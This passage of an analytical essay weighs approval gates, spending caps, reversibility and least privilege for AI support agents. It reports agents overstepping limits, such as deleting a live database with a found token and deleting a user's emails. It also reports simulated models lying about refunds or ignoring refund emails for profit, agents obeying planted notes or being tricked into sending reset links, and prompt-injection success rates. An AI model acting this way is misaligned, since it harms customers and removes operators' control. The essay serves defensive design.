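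These incidents don't give an error rate, because nobody has published how many inboxes OpenClaw tidied without trouble. News coverage favours dramatic failures, while companies have little reason to announce small ones, so the record could overstate or understate how often agents fail. Benchmarks do give rates, but for simulated customers. A short trial may not reveal the rate either. An agent that gets one refund in 2,000 wrong would probably look flawless in a week's trial, yet at 10,000 refunds a month it would make about five mistakes. The incidents support a narrower claim than the premise: an instruction to the model is not a dependable control, and good behaviour on a small test doesn't show that the instruction will hold on a larger job.

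### The thin record on refunds

Documented cases of real agents paying refunds wrongly are scarce. The nearest example concerns a discount, and it rests on an unverified Reddit post. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* reports a small UK business owner's claim that the business's chatbot offered a customer 25% off and then let him negotiate up to 80%. The customer placed an order for more than £8,000, refused to let the owner cancel it and threatened to go to small claims court.

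There is more evidence about refunds that customers never received, though most of it comes from simulations. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses, has them operate a vending machine business for a simulated year and try to finish with as much money as possible. Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,017. According to the business magazine Inc., it offered one customer a $3.50 refund and then reconsidered, and Andon Labs listed "lying to customers about refunds" among the model's tactics.

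In a later version, in which models compete, Claude Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that in one run Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* points out that the models knew they were in a simulation. They had also been instructed to maximise money, in terms few shops would use with a support agent. In an earlier trial with real customers, the model promised refunds that it never processed, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*.

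These results show a weakness in the argument for approval gates. A gate on `issue_refund` only holds refunds that the agent proposes, so it can't catch an agent that ignores the customer's email, or promises a refund and never calls the tool. To find those cases, the shop would have to audit its records for refund requests that led to no tool call.

### Who bears the harm and what they get back

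Yue lost her own emails, and she had chosen the agent. The damage at PocketOS spread to people who had no say in using one. TechRound reports that when people arrived to collect their rental cars, staff could not match them with bookings. Those drivers had probably never heard of Cursor or PocketOS.

Nearly all the harm at Instagram fell on outsiders. Meta notified at least 20,225 people that strangers had compromised their accounts, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, which draws on a filing with Maine's attorney general. The true number of victims may be lower. In a letter to Nebraska, Meta called its count of 37 users there an upper bound because some of the logins may have come from the real owners. The attacks began around 17 April and Meta discovered the flaw on 31 May, so the tool sent bad links for about six weeks.

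Only some of the damage could be undone. Railway restored PocketOS's data within 30 minutes after its chief executive and Crane made contact, using backups that had seemed to be gone. But Crane still describes 30 hours of disruption, and the restored database didn't help a driver who had already gone home without a car. Meta cancelled the outstanding reset links and made affected users verify their identity before logging in again. But anyone who had taken over an account could have read its private messages, and Meta couldn't reverse that. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports that stolen short usernames, some worth six-figure sums, changed hands within minutes and that sellers offered them on Telegram, a messaging service.

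So the third premise holds for some actions, including those that disclose information or give someone else control of an account, but it is much weaker for others. If the shop's agent changes an address by mistake and the shop notices before sending anything there, an employee can change it back.

### Why a company might check too little

Suppose that a wrong address change costs the account holder $400 on average and costs the shop $100 in staff time and compensation. A check that costs the shop $250 for each wrong change it prevents would save $500 in total losses. The check would be worth having when both parties' losses are counted, but the shop would lose $150 for each wrong change prevented, so a shop that considers only its own finances will leave the check out.

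The share of the loss that falls on the company itself varies a great deal. PocketOS bore much of the damage from its own agent, and the business owner in the Reddit story stood to lose thousands of pounds on materials alone. Companies in that position already have a strong reason to install checks, so when they don't, they seem more likely to be unaware of the risk than indifferent to other people.

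Who loses money from an error also matters. An agent that overpays a refund loses the shop's money, but a wrongly refused refund is the customer's loss, and the customer may not pursue a small sum. A shop that followed its own interest would therefore require approval for large refunds but not for refusals, which would protect its money but do little for the customers who needed help.

Companies are already shifting losses from personal agents' mistakes onto users. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citi and Ally Bank have warned customers that they could be held responsible for mistakes by AI agents with access to their accounts. Citi's user agreement makes customers responsible for what an outside agent does once they authorise it, and Target treats purchases through an agent as authorised by the customer.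 These terms don't automatically override federal consumer law. They also concern agents that customers chose, so they don't show that a shop can pass on the cost of its own agent's errors. But they leave much of the loss with users, who often can't build an approval gate, even though the company that supplies the agent could.

### What a check would have stopped

The fifth premise is easiest to test against each incident separately. The last column gives the control that would most plausibly have prevented the harm.

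| Incident | Who lost most | Control before the action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw deletes emails | The user | Approval gate in the software, covering deletion |
| Cursor's agent deletes PocketOS's database | PocketOS, rental firms and their customers | A token without access to live data, or a delay before deletion |
| Meta's tool sends reset links to strangers | Account holders | Code that compares the address with the one on file |
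| Cursor's support bot invents a policy | Subscribers and Cursor | A check of replies against actual policies |
| UK shop's chatbot gives 80% off (unverified) | The shop owner | A maximum discount set in code |

Human approval is the obvious remedy only in the OpenClaw case, where Yue had asked the agent to get approval before acting. An approval gate in the software would have worked even after the model lost her instruction.

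A human reviewer might not have helped at Instagram. A reviewer who saw a request to send a reset link to an email address would have had no reason to refuse it unless the screen also showed the address on file. Software that could show both addresses could also compare them and refuse the request if they didn't match, without involving anyone. Meta says it will fix this verification step before relaunching the tool. The comparison takes almost no time, whereas a person needs minutes for each request and may get it wrong.

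The PocketOS deletion shows that a gate has to cover every route to the action. The agent sent a command directly to Railway with a token it had found, so a gate on named tools, such as one labelled "delete database", would have missed it. Railway was better placed to intervene. Its dashboard already delayed the same deletion by 48 hours so that users could change their minds, but the older route the agent took had no such delay. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, writes that the company has since added one. Although his employer's product had the flaw, the remedy is sound because it doesn't depend on what the agent intended or on whether anyone was watching.

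Cursor's support bot needed a different kind of check because its error was in the text of a reply. A gate that covered only changes to money or records would have stopped neither that error nor the one about bereavement fares in *Moffatt*.

### Whether liability and reputation are enough

A critic could accept the evidence so far and still argue that companies already have enough incentive to control their agents. Air Canada paid for its chatbot's error, and Truell had to correct Cursor's invented policy himself after a public row. Insurance could strengthen these incentives. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Lloyd's of London launched insurance, offered through the startup Armilla, against court claims by customers or others harmed by a faulty AI product. An insurer that must pay those claims has reason to charge careless companies more, and it can probably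 judge a company's controls better than a legislator could. On this view, a general duty to install approval gates would add cost and write one design into law.

This is a serious objection, and it may be correct for large, visible losses. It is weaker when victims don't know that an agent caused their loss, or when the sum is too small to pursue. Jake Moffatt went to a tribunal over about C$650, but most people wouldn't, and insurance against court claims doesn't pay people who never bring one. Cursor's customers discovered the bot's mistake quickly because they were software developers who discussed it on popular forums. A bot that misinformed an electricity company's elderly customers in separate phone calls could continue for much longer.

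The Instagram case is evidence both for and against a duty to check. Meta had a reputation to protect and regulators to fear, yet the flaw stayed open for about six weeks. But by Meta's account, the flaw resulted from a bug in code that should have verified the address, not from a decision to save money. A duty to check would not have helped, because Meta believed it was already checking, though a duty to test the check might have.

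FINRA, the US brokerage industry's regulator, sets expectations in advance rather than relying on liability alone. In its 2026 oversight report, it warned firms to develop procedures for agents that might act beyond what the user intended, but left each firm to choose its controls. This seems a reasonable middle position for industries with an active regulator, which most online shops don't have.

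### Trivial actions and the cost of waiting

Most of what a support agent does is harmless, such as looking up orders, reading delivery dates and sending receipts. If a person had to approve all of it, the agent would save very little work, and the few dangerous requests would sit in a long queue of routine ones. Reviewers would probably develop approval fatigue, which means they pay less attention as requests pile up.

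This is a good argument against requiring approval for every action, but it leaves room for requiring it for some. Deciding which ones is difficult because the tool's name isn't always enough to go on. The same `send_email` tool can deliver a receipt to a customer or a termination notice to a landlord. A company also has to sort actions by their content and recipient, and it will sometimes make mistakes.

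Delay is a harder problem because it hurts the people the check is meant to protect. The security blog Cybersecguru, quoted in Krebs on Security (2026), describes Instagram's human support as notoriously poor, with account recovery sometimes taking weeks. According to the blog, Meta presumably built the assistant to help legitimate users who were stuck. Someone who runs a small business through Instagram could lose more from a three-week lockout than from a small risk of theft.

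California lawmakers have also treated waiting as a harm. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), a rule that starts on 1 January requires businesses to try to connect customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call them back. The rule doesn't cover approval of an agent's actions, but in a small company the same employees would probably take those calls and review the held actions, so a long approval queue could make customers wait longer for a person.

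A check in code avoids most of this delay. Comparing two email addresses takes a fraction of a second, and a user whose address matches won't notice it. But the check blocks people who have lost access to their old email account as well as thieves, and those people are among the ones who most need account recovery. They need another way to prove who they are, which may well mean waiting for a person to check, though they are a much smaller group than everyone who forgets a password.

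### The comparison with human clerks

Shops let clerks issue refunds without approval, even though clerks make mistakes. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, says in the Krebs on Security article that attackers can trick human support staff into giving them access during account recovery, just as they can trick a bot. If an agent errs less often than the clerk it replaces, it seems inconsistent to require approval only for the agent.

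Clerks work within limits, though. Shops often let clerks issue refunds up to a set amount and refer larger ones to a manager, and a bank teller usually can't waive an identity check just because a customer is persuasive. The comparison therefore supports giving agents similar limits, but it doesn't justify giving them access that no clerk would have, such as the token that covered everything in PocketOS's Railway account.

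One reason to be somewhat stricter with agents than with clerks is that a trick that works on an agent can work in every conversation until someone fixes the flaw, whereas the next clerk may be more suspicious or remember last week's warning. Instructions for fooling Instagram's assistant spread through Telegram channels on 31 May, and attackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official that weekend. Abdelwahab also observes, without measuring it, that a person who notices a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent often carries on and can make things worse.

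If a company could show that its agent made fewer and smaller errors than its clerks under the same limits, and that the same trick couldn't fool it thousands of times, there would be little reason to require more approval for the agent than for the clerks. Few companies have published such evidence.

### Checks that only appear to work

A weak check can be worse than none because people take more risks when they think they are safe. Yue had told OpenClaw to wait for her approval, and after weeks of good results she gave it her real inbox. After the deletion, Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected." Both relied on text that a model could ignore or lose. If they had known nothing would stop the agent, they might have given it less access.

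Crane proposes that destructive operations require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as typing the name of the volume or answering a text message. A developer can test such a gate by having the agent attempt a forbidden deletion and seeing whether it goes through. Testing an instruction in a prompt is much less informative, since the instruction may work in a short session and fail in a long one.

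Crane's proposal doesn't address reviewers who approve whatever appears on the screen. If a law required a person to approve every action, the cheapest way for a company to comply would be to employ such reviewers, and it could then cite their approval if a customer complained. How much this objection matters depends on how many harmful actions real reviewers catch. It is the most serious objection to requiring approval for every action, because adding more approvals makes the problem worse.

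### The conclusion that survives

Some actions still need a control before they run. The case for one is strongest when the action would harm someone other than the company and nobody could put the harm right. The control can be a person's approval, a limit on access, a rule in code or a delay during which someone can cancel the action.

This conclusion would not apply to a company able to show that it can reverse everything its agent does, or that it bears all the losses itself. Few shops could show either for an agent that edits accounts. A shop whose agent can only refund up to $50 to the card used for the purchase might come close, but only because it limited what the agent can do, which is itself a control set before the agent acts.

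## Which actions need approval and which only need a way back

Before a company can decide which of its agent's actions to hold, it needs a list of them. Nannini and colleagues recommend an inventory of everything the agent does to the outside world, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The shop's inventory is short: refunds, account changes and emails. It then has to sort individual tool calls as well as tools, and five properties matter most:

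- Whether anyone can put things back as they were, how fast and at what cost.
- How large the loss is if the action is wrong, counting time and distress as well as money.
- How many people the action reaches.
- Who bears the loss. The shop may gamble with its own $180, but it has less right to gamble with a customer's.
- What the action makes possible next. Changing an account's email address costs nothing in itself, but whoever controls the new address can usually request a password reset and then use the saved card.

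### What counts as reversible

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, define five classes of reversibility that software can assign to a tool call before it runs. The examples here are invented ones for the shop:

| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Looking up an order | Act alone |
| Restorable | Editing an internal note that nobody outside has seen | Act, then notify |
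| Compensable | Adding store credit that staff can cancel | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Changing the email address used to log in | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Emailing a customer's details to a stranger | Never act alone |

An action is restorable only if it meets three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. An email that an outsider has read fails the last condition, because the shop can delete its own copy or send a correction but can't undo the reading.

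Undoing an action can also do damage. In all eight of Waghmare and Sufi's tests that included a colleague's later edits, restoring a saved copy of the file erased those edits. If the shop reversed a wrong address by restoring yesterday's whole customer record, it could delete a phone number the customer added this morning. The shop should restore only the address, and only if nobody has changed it since the error.

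People also disagree about how to classify an action. In their draft list of 536 real tools, Waghmare and Sufi rated 115 as irreversible. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools again, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the list and 67 were stricter. Some differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. A company that relies on an undo should therefore write down those assumptions and test the undo before it needs it.

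Irreversibility isn't a good enough reason to refuse an action outright. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that blocks any change for which it can't find a good enough way back. They tested it with six models on τ²-bench, a benchmark where agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The gate raised four models' average scores on the airline tasks but lowered five models' scores on the retail tasks, one of them from 0.455 to 0.213. The scores measure completed tasks, not harm prevented, so they don't settle whether the gate was worth having, but they suggest that customers often want actions that can't be undone.

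### How many real actions are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the best available source, covers 998,481 tool calls that other companies' software made with Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

That share probably doesn't hold for a support agent, so requiring approval for every irreversible action could mean more reviews than it would at that share. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and customer service for a few percent at most. The sample also overrepresents agents that make many calls in a row, such as coding agents that edit the same files repeatedly. In the opening example of the shop, one of the agent's three consequential actions was an email, which can't be unsent.

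Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified each call in isolation. A change of address followed by a refund would have appeared as two calls, so the study can't show how often harmless-looking steps combine to cause harm. Claude also judged that 73% of calls had a person involved in some way, which Anthropic treats as an upper bound because the model sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

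The study also rated groups of similar calls for risk on a scale from 1 to 10. Sending meeting reminders automatically averaged 1.7, while retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4. The reminders scored lower even though they can't be unsent and looking up a record changes nothing in the database. The scores are rough, but they show why a company needs to consider the size of the loss separately from whether the action can be undone.

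### Confidence is a different question

A model's reported confidence isn't enough to decide which actions to hold for approval, because it concerns how likely a mistake is, not how much harm it would do. A price announcement to 40,000 customers may need a check even when the agent reports 99% confidence. Looking up an order doesn't need one, even when the agent reports low confidence about which of two orders to look up first.

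Models are also poor judges of their own work, at least in coding. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked the same models to review the solutions and estimate how likely each was to be correct. The reviewers were far too optimistic, and one model that succeeded on 22% of the tasks predicted a 77% success rate. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence without removing it.

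Training can improve an agent's predictions of its own failure. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model on recordings of its own attempts at text games and simulated shopping. Before training, the model's confidence at each step predicted eventual success little better than chance. Afterwards, a step from a successful attempt scored higher than a step from a failed one between 68% and 85% of the time. The trained model was better at recognising tasks it would fail than at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. It might therefore help the shop pick out difficult kinds of request, but it would be less useful for finding one wrong refund among many similar ones.

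*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists low confidence as one reason for human review, alongside high impact, irreversibility, novelty and effects outside the organisation. This is a sensible use of confidence, since high confidence doesn't exempt an action from review when one of the other reasons applies.

### When a review pays for itself

Reviewing an action is worthwhile when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

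p × c × L > k + (1 − p) × f × V

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, c is the catch rate (the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops), and L is the loss to everyone affected if a wrong action goes through. On the other side, k is the cost of the review and the delay, f is the share of good actions that the reviewer rejects, and V is the value lost per good action rejected.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of the agent's refunds are wrong, that a review costs $2 and that reviewers never reject a good refund. If reviewers catch 60% of the wrong refunds, reviewing saves money once the loss from a wrong refund exceeds about $167. If they catch only 13.6%, the rate at which paid testers caught a coding agent's dangerous commands in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the loss has to exceed about $735. A $180 refund is therefore just worth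 reviewing at the 60% catch rate and clearly not at 13.6%.

Wrong rejections also raise the threshold. If the 60% reviewer also rejects 5% of good refunds, and each rejection costs $50 in lost business and extra work, the break-even loss rises from $167 to about $371. These errors matter even more when the review is nearly free. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter, reports that by Anthropic's measurements, a model reviewer for its coding agent wrongly stopped 0.4% of actions in real use. At $50 each, those errors would cost about 20 cents per action, far more than a one-cent review.

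If the reviewer were perfect, the rule would reduce to an older one, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calls the standard cost-loss model. Under that model, a review is worthwhile when the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss. If a review costs a fifth of the loss, the chance of a fault must be above 20%.

The inputs to this calculation are hard to obtain. A shop can't set p to zero just because its agent made no errors in testing. Lonkar (2026) makes this point formally about software that reads invoices and bank statements, in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*. After 150 correct test refunds, the true error rate could still be about 2%, at 95% confidence. To measure the reviewers, Lonkar would record how often they correct a machine's error, accept one, change something that was right or pass the case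 on. The shop can estimate c and f from those counts.

The cost of a review also changes during the day. *Queue & AI* (2026) models the extra waiting that each minute of a reviewer's time causes for everything else in the queue, but it is a theoretical paper and gives no typical figure. If a busy afternoon raises the cost of a review (k) from $2 to $6, the break-even loss at a 60% catch rate rises from $167 to $500. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that when staff can't handle every case worth reviewing, they should take the ones with the largest expected saving after costs, which may not be the ones most likely to be wrong.

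Some actions that fail this test may still be worth reviewing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for errors that spread because later actions build on unchecked ones. In its illustration, the expected harm from one unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of a review, yet the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions. If errors didn't spread, the cheapest policy would be to review none. The numbers are made up to show how the model behaves, but a wrong entry in a customer's record can plausibly mislead an agent for months.

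The rule also unfairly treats everyone's losses as interchangeable, so a $400 loss to a customer who can't pay the rent counts the same as a $400 loss to the shop. A company could correct for this by giving more weight to losses that fall on people who have little money or no say in whether the agent is used. It would have to judge how much more, because the formula doesn't set the weight.

### Delays, drafts and credits

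A reliable way back reduces L, often by enough to make approval unnecessary. If a mistake costs $600, then with the same invented figures and a 60% catch rate, a $2 review prevents $7.20 of expected loss and is worthwhile. If the shop can recover 90% of the loss at a cost of $5, the mistake costs only $65, and the same $2 review would prevent just 78 cents of expected loss.

This is a reason to doubt part of the advice from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests a baseline in which agents read data without approval, one reviewer approves low-risk changes, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. But a small change that the shop can easily reverse probably doesn't need a reviewer at all.

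Delayed sending keeps an email in an outbox for, say, 20 minutes, and the shop can cancel it only during that time. The delay is useful only if something might reveal the mistake in time, such as the customer replying "that's not what I asked for" or a second program comparing the email with the order. It doesn't suit login codes or fraud warnings, which are worthless if they arrive late.

A draft stays unsent until a person sends it, so it works as an approval gate and takes about as much human effort as one. A delayed email, by contrast, goes out even if nobody looks at it. Drafts suit messages such as a notice ending a tenancy, where an unwanted message is much worse than a late one. Most order updates are better sent after a short delay, or immediately.

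A cooling-off period limits what a changed account can do. After a change of email address, the shop could warn the old address and, for 72 hours, allow only that address to reset the password or cancel the change. It would also hide the saved cards and past orders meanwhile, because it couldn't take that information back from a thief. The account holder can spot a false request better than any reviewer because she knows whether she made it. If the wait costs honest customers 20 cents each on average and the warning exposes 40% of wrong changes, then at the same 2% error rate the measure is worthwhile when a wrong change would cause a loss of more than $25. It fails when a thief also controls the old inbox, and it is hard on customers who changed their address because they had lost access to the old one.

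Deletion can have a similar waiting period, like the 48 hours Railway's dashboard allowed before destroying a volume. The data has to stay intact during the wait, and the agent must have no way to skip it.

A shop can cancel store credit until the customer spends it, but once a card refund has arrived, the shop has to ask for the money back or sue. The agent could therefore give credit freely as goodwill, for example after a late delivery, while the shop checks card refunds more closely. Credit can't replace money the shop legally owes, though. When someone withdraws from an online purchase, EU law requires the trader to repay by the original payment method unless the customer expressly agrees to something else.

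### A thousand refunds just under the limit

Suppose the shop uses the break-even figure of $167 as its limit, and a thief finds a story that the agent always believes. If he requests 1,000 refunds of $166, the agent pays them all without review and the shop loses $166,000. The limit fails because it was calculated as if each refund were a separate risk with a 2% chance of error, but the chance is close to 100% for every refund the thief requests.

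A developer building a support agent for Shopify merchants described a similar plan on Shopify's forum, in *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*. The plan was to cap each refund at $200 or the value of the order, pause the agent after a run of errors and keep a verifiable record of every action. It did not cap total refunds, and the pause might not stop fraud, since a fraudulent refund that goes through would register as a success.

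The shop needs cumulative limits, which cap the total the agent pays out over a period, both to each customer and overall. The overall limit matters because a thief can open many accounts. With a cap of $5,000 a day, enforced by the software that makes the payments, the agent would stop after 30 of the $166 refunds. The next request would go to a person, who should see all 30 refunds together because no single one shows the pattern. Refusing the request automatically would be a mistake, because a faulty batch of lamps could produce 100 honest refunds in a morning.

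### An address change followed by a refund

Stein observes that some agent actions are harmful only in combination. For example, a thief might change the address on an account so that its owner is never told about a refund. The estimated loss from the first action should therefore include the likely loss from any later actions it makes possible.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that takes an agent's earlier steps into account. Once the agent has read data, the rule treats any later call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied this and simpler rules to 2,158 recorded benchmark runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could link a successful attack to a particular action in 29 runs. Holding only high-severity actions for approval would have caught 9 of these, holding every action that changes something would have caught 18,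 and the rule that considers earlier steps would have caught all 29. That rule needed 1,904 approvals across 1,209 harmless runs, only nine more than holding every change. The entire improvement came from treating web page requests as a possible way to leak data, so the gain might be smaller or absent with other attacks.

The shop's simplest remedy is to refund only the card used for the purchase and send the receipt to both the old and new email addresses. A thief then gains nothing from the refund, and an honest customer who has changed email provider gets the money without waiting. The shop would still want to require approval for a refund to a different card soon after an email address change.

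### One email or a mailing list

An email that wrongly promises a customer $10 costs the shop $10. The same email to 40,000 subscribers would cost $20,000 if one in 20 claimed the money. If the chance of this error is 2% and a reviewer would catch it 60% of the time, reviewing the mailing prevents an expected loss of $240, so a $50 review is worth it. A $2 check of the single email isn't, because it prevents an expected loss of only 12 cents. The shop could also send the message to 200 people first and wait an hour before sending the rest. It couldn't recall those 200 emails, but a mistake caught in that hour would probably cost about $100.

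Software can't always tell which emails need approval by counting recipients. An address such as `all-customers@` appears as one recipient in the tool call but can reach 40,000 people, so the check has to look up who receives mail sent to it. Even an email to one person can be high-stakes, as with a tenant's mistaken notice to a landlord.

### A refusal

When the agent wrongly tells a customer that she isn't entitled to a $180 refund, no tool runs, so an approval gate can't catch the mistake. The shop can fix this by adding a `decline_refund` tool and closing a refund request only after the agent has called either that tool or `issue_refund`. Software can then count refusals, hold them or send them to a person. Requests that stay open for more than a day should go to staff, in case the agent keeps the customer talking and never decides.

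With the same invented figures, reviewing a $180 refusal costs $2 and prevents an expected loss of $2.16, so it is barely worthwhile. The expected loss counts the customer's loss, which would not appear in the shop's own accounts.

Most refusals of this kind can be reversed, because the shop can still pay next week. But the shop won't discover its mistake unless the customer objects, and many people will take the first answer as final. The refusal should include a way to reach a person who can overturn it. A slow appeal doesn't help when the need is urgent. If a travel site's agent refuses to unlock an account on the morning of a flight, the customer needs someone who can overrule it before the plane leaves.

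## Limiting what the agent is able to do

Limiting what an agent can do prevents some mistakes without a reviewer. If the shop's payment system rejects any refund above the order value, the agent can't issue a $1,800 refund on a $180 order. This is an example of least privilege, the principle of giving an agent only the access its task needs, which is much older than language models. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle to AI agents after a review of 89 sources. It argues that software should authorise each tool call separately, rather than give the agent a broad credential at the start and trust it from then on.

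### An instruction and a missing permission

The OpenClaw and PocketOS deletions showed that an agent can act against an instruction in its prompt. Withholding a permission works whether or not the model follows instructions, because the system that holds the money or the data rejects the call. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) write that relying on a model to enforce a written policy on itself is "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave."

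*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a simulated customer-service desk with a written guideline that capped store credit at $100. Testers planted false notes in its records claiming that managers had already approved more. One agent treated the notes as overriding the guideline and issued the credit, while another model, Claude Opus 4.6, refused. A cap in the software that issues credit would have protected the company with either model.

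Models can also mistake real instructions for attacks. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a support agent ignored its operator's script for retaining customers because the script looked like prompt injection. The same agent followed its $500 refund limit and escalated an $899 refund. An operator can't rely on written rules if the model decides which ones are genuine.

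Access limits are already common. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products, including coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, and found that 16 let users limit what the agent can access. These limits tend to loosen over time, because each click on "always allow" adds a permission and nothing later removes it. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live systems during development work.

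A customer-service agent typically connects to customer records, a ticketing system, a payment service, email or chat, and a knowledge base, according to Nannini and colleagues. Each connection needs its own limits, enforced outside the language model.

### Email

With read-only access, the shop's agent can answer questions about past messages but can't write to anyone. With draft-only access, it can prepare a reply for a person to send. Either restriction has to apply to the agent's credential for the mail account. If the shop removes the sending tool but leaves a password that can send mail where the agent can find it, the agent may use the password directly, as the agent at PocketOS did with the token it found.

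If the agent has to send email itself, the shop can remove the recipient from the tool's arguments. The model then supplies only the message, and the shop's software fills in the customer's email address on file. An agent that also writes to couriers and suppliers needs a list of approved recipients that only staff can change.

Personal agents are harder to restrict because their users often write to new people. If the agent is allowed to reply to anyone who has written first, a stranger could get on the list of allowed recipients by sending an email. Limiting the list to people the user has written to before is safer, but it wouldn't stop a mistaken notice to a landlord, who would already be on it.

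Limiting emails to approved recipients also doesn't make their content safe. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent has permission to send mail, planted text can still make it leak data in a plausible email. For routine messages, the shop can have the model choose a template and let software fill in the order number and amount. The model then has no free text where it could put another customer's details.

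### Refunds

The `issue_refund` tool needs an order number and an amount, but it shouldn't accept a card number or bank account. The payment system can look up the original payment and return the money there, so neither the model nor a thief chooses the destination. It can also calculate the most that the agent may still refund:

refundable amount = amount paid − refunds already made

If the shop has already refunded $100 of a $180 order, the agent can pay at most $80 more. The payment system has to reserve that $80 as soon as it accepts a request for it. Otherwise two simultaneous $80 requests could both pass the check and pay out $160.

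Repeated calls can cause a smaller error that this formula doesn't catch. Suppose the agent refunds $50 of a new $180 order, the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, and the agent tries again. The customer would get $100, which is still less than the order value. The shop can prevent this by giving each refund a unique reference, so the payment system recognises the second call as a repeat.

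Refund caps per customer and per day also belong in the payment system. A total kept in the conversation resets to zero in every new chat, and a total kept by one agent leaves out refunds that another agent pays. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on accumulated totals as one of the main gaps in current methods of authorising agents, so a shop may have to build these limits itself.

Some honest customers will need something the limits don't allow, such as a refund to a new card because the bank closed the old one. Staff can handle these cases with their own access. If the shop gave the agent a tool for exceptions, a thief would pose as one of these customers to get the agent to use it.

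### Account changes and the customer's identity

A single `update_account` tool that can edit every field is easy to build but gives the agent too much power. The shop could instead let the agent edit delivery instructions directly but only request a change of login email. Ordinary software would then send a one-time code to the old address and change the login email after the customer enters the code in a form. The agent never handles the code, so nobody can persuade it to accept a wrong one.

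The shop should also verify the customer's identity in ordinary software rather than leave the check to the model. In one test in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the model compared a customer's email and billing address with the record and decided that the two matches were enough. By then it could see the customer's fraud flag and the staff's private notes. It reasoned that it shouldn't share them, but nothing else prevented it from disclosing them to whoever was typing.

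That judgement can fail. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes attacks on a system built with Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for payments through agents. When attackers tried to make the system override its identity limits, it exposed another user's data in 2 of 10 trials. Ten trials are too few to give a reliable rate, but the results varied even between similar prompts, and an identity check should be consistent.

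A safer design requires the customer to log in before the agent can reach any account. The software stores the account number with the session and adds it to each tool call, so the model cannot specify a different account. Someone who claims to be another customer may still mislead the model, but its tools reach only the logged-in customer's account. This doesn't help if a thief has stolen the customer's password. Requests by email need the same login step, for example through a link, because a sender's address is easy to forge.

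### Credentials for a single action

These limits are much weaker if the agent also holds a permanent credential for the whole payment system, because it could bypass the refund tool altogether. The shop can issue a credential for each refund instead:

1. The agent proposes refunding $180 for a particular order.
2. Software outside the model confirms that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and that $180 is still refundable.
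3. The software creates a credential that works once, only for that order and amount, and expires after a minute.
4. The refund code presents the credential to the payment system, which rejects any other order, a larger amount or a second use.

The credential goes straight to the refund code, so the model never sees it and can't leak it. Most of the protection comes from the second step, because if the software granted whatever the agent requested, it would issue a valid credential even for the wrong refund.

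*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a related system for coding agents. The system creates permissions from trusted input, stores them where the model can't read or change them, and checks them before every tool call. When one agent passes work to another, the second gets a narrower set of permissions. In the shop, a helper agent that only reads messages from couriers would not get permission to pay refunds.

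### Text that borrows the agent's authority

Prompt injection is the main security reason for these limits, because even good models sometimes follow planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants launched more than 271,000 attacks against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. These rates may be too high for a thief writing to a shop, because the participants could see the whole conversation and a thief usually can't. But even at 0.5%, a thief who can try 1,000 times would expect about five successes.

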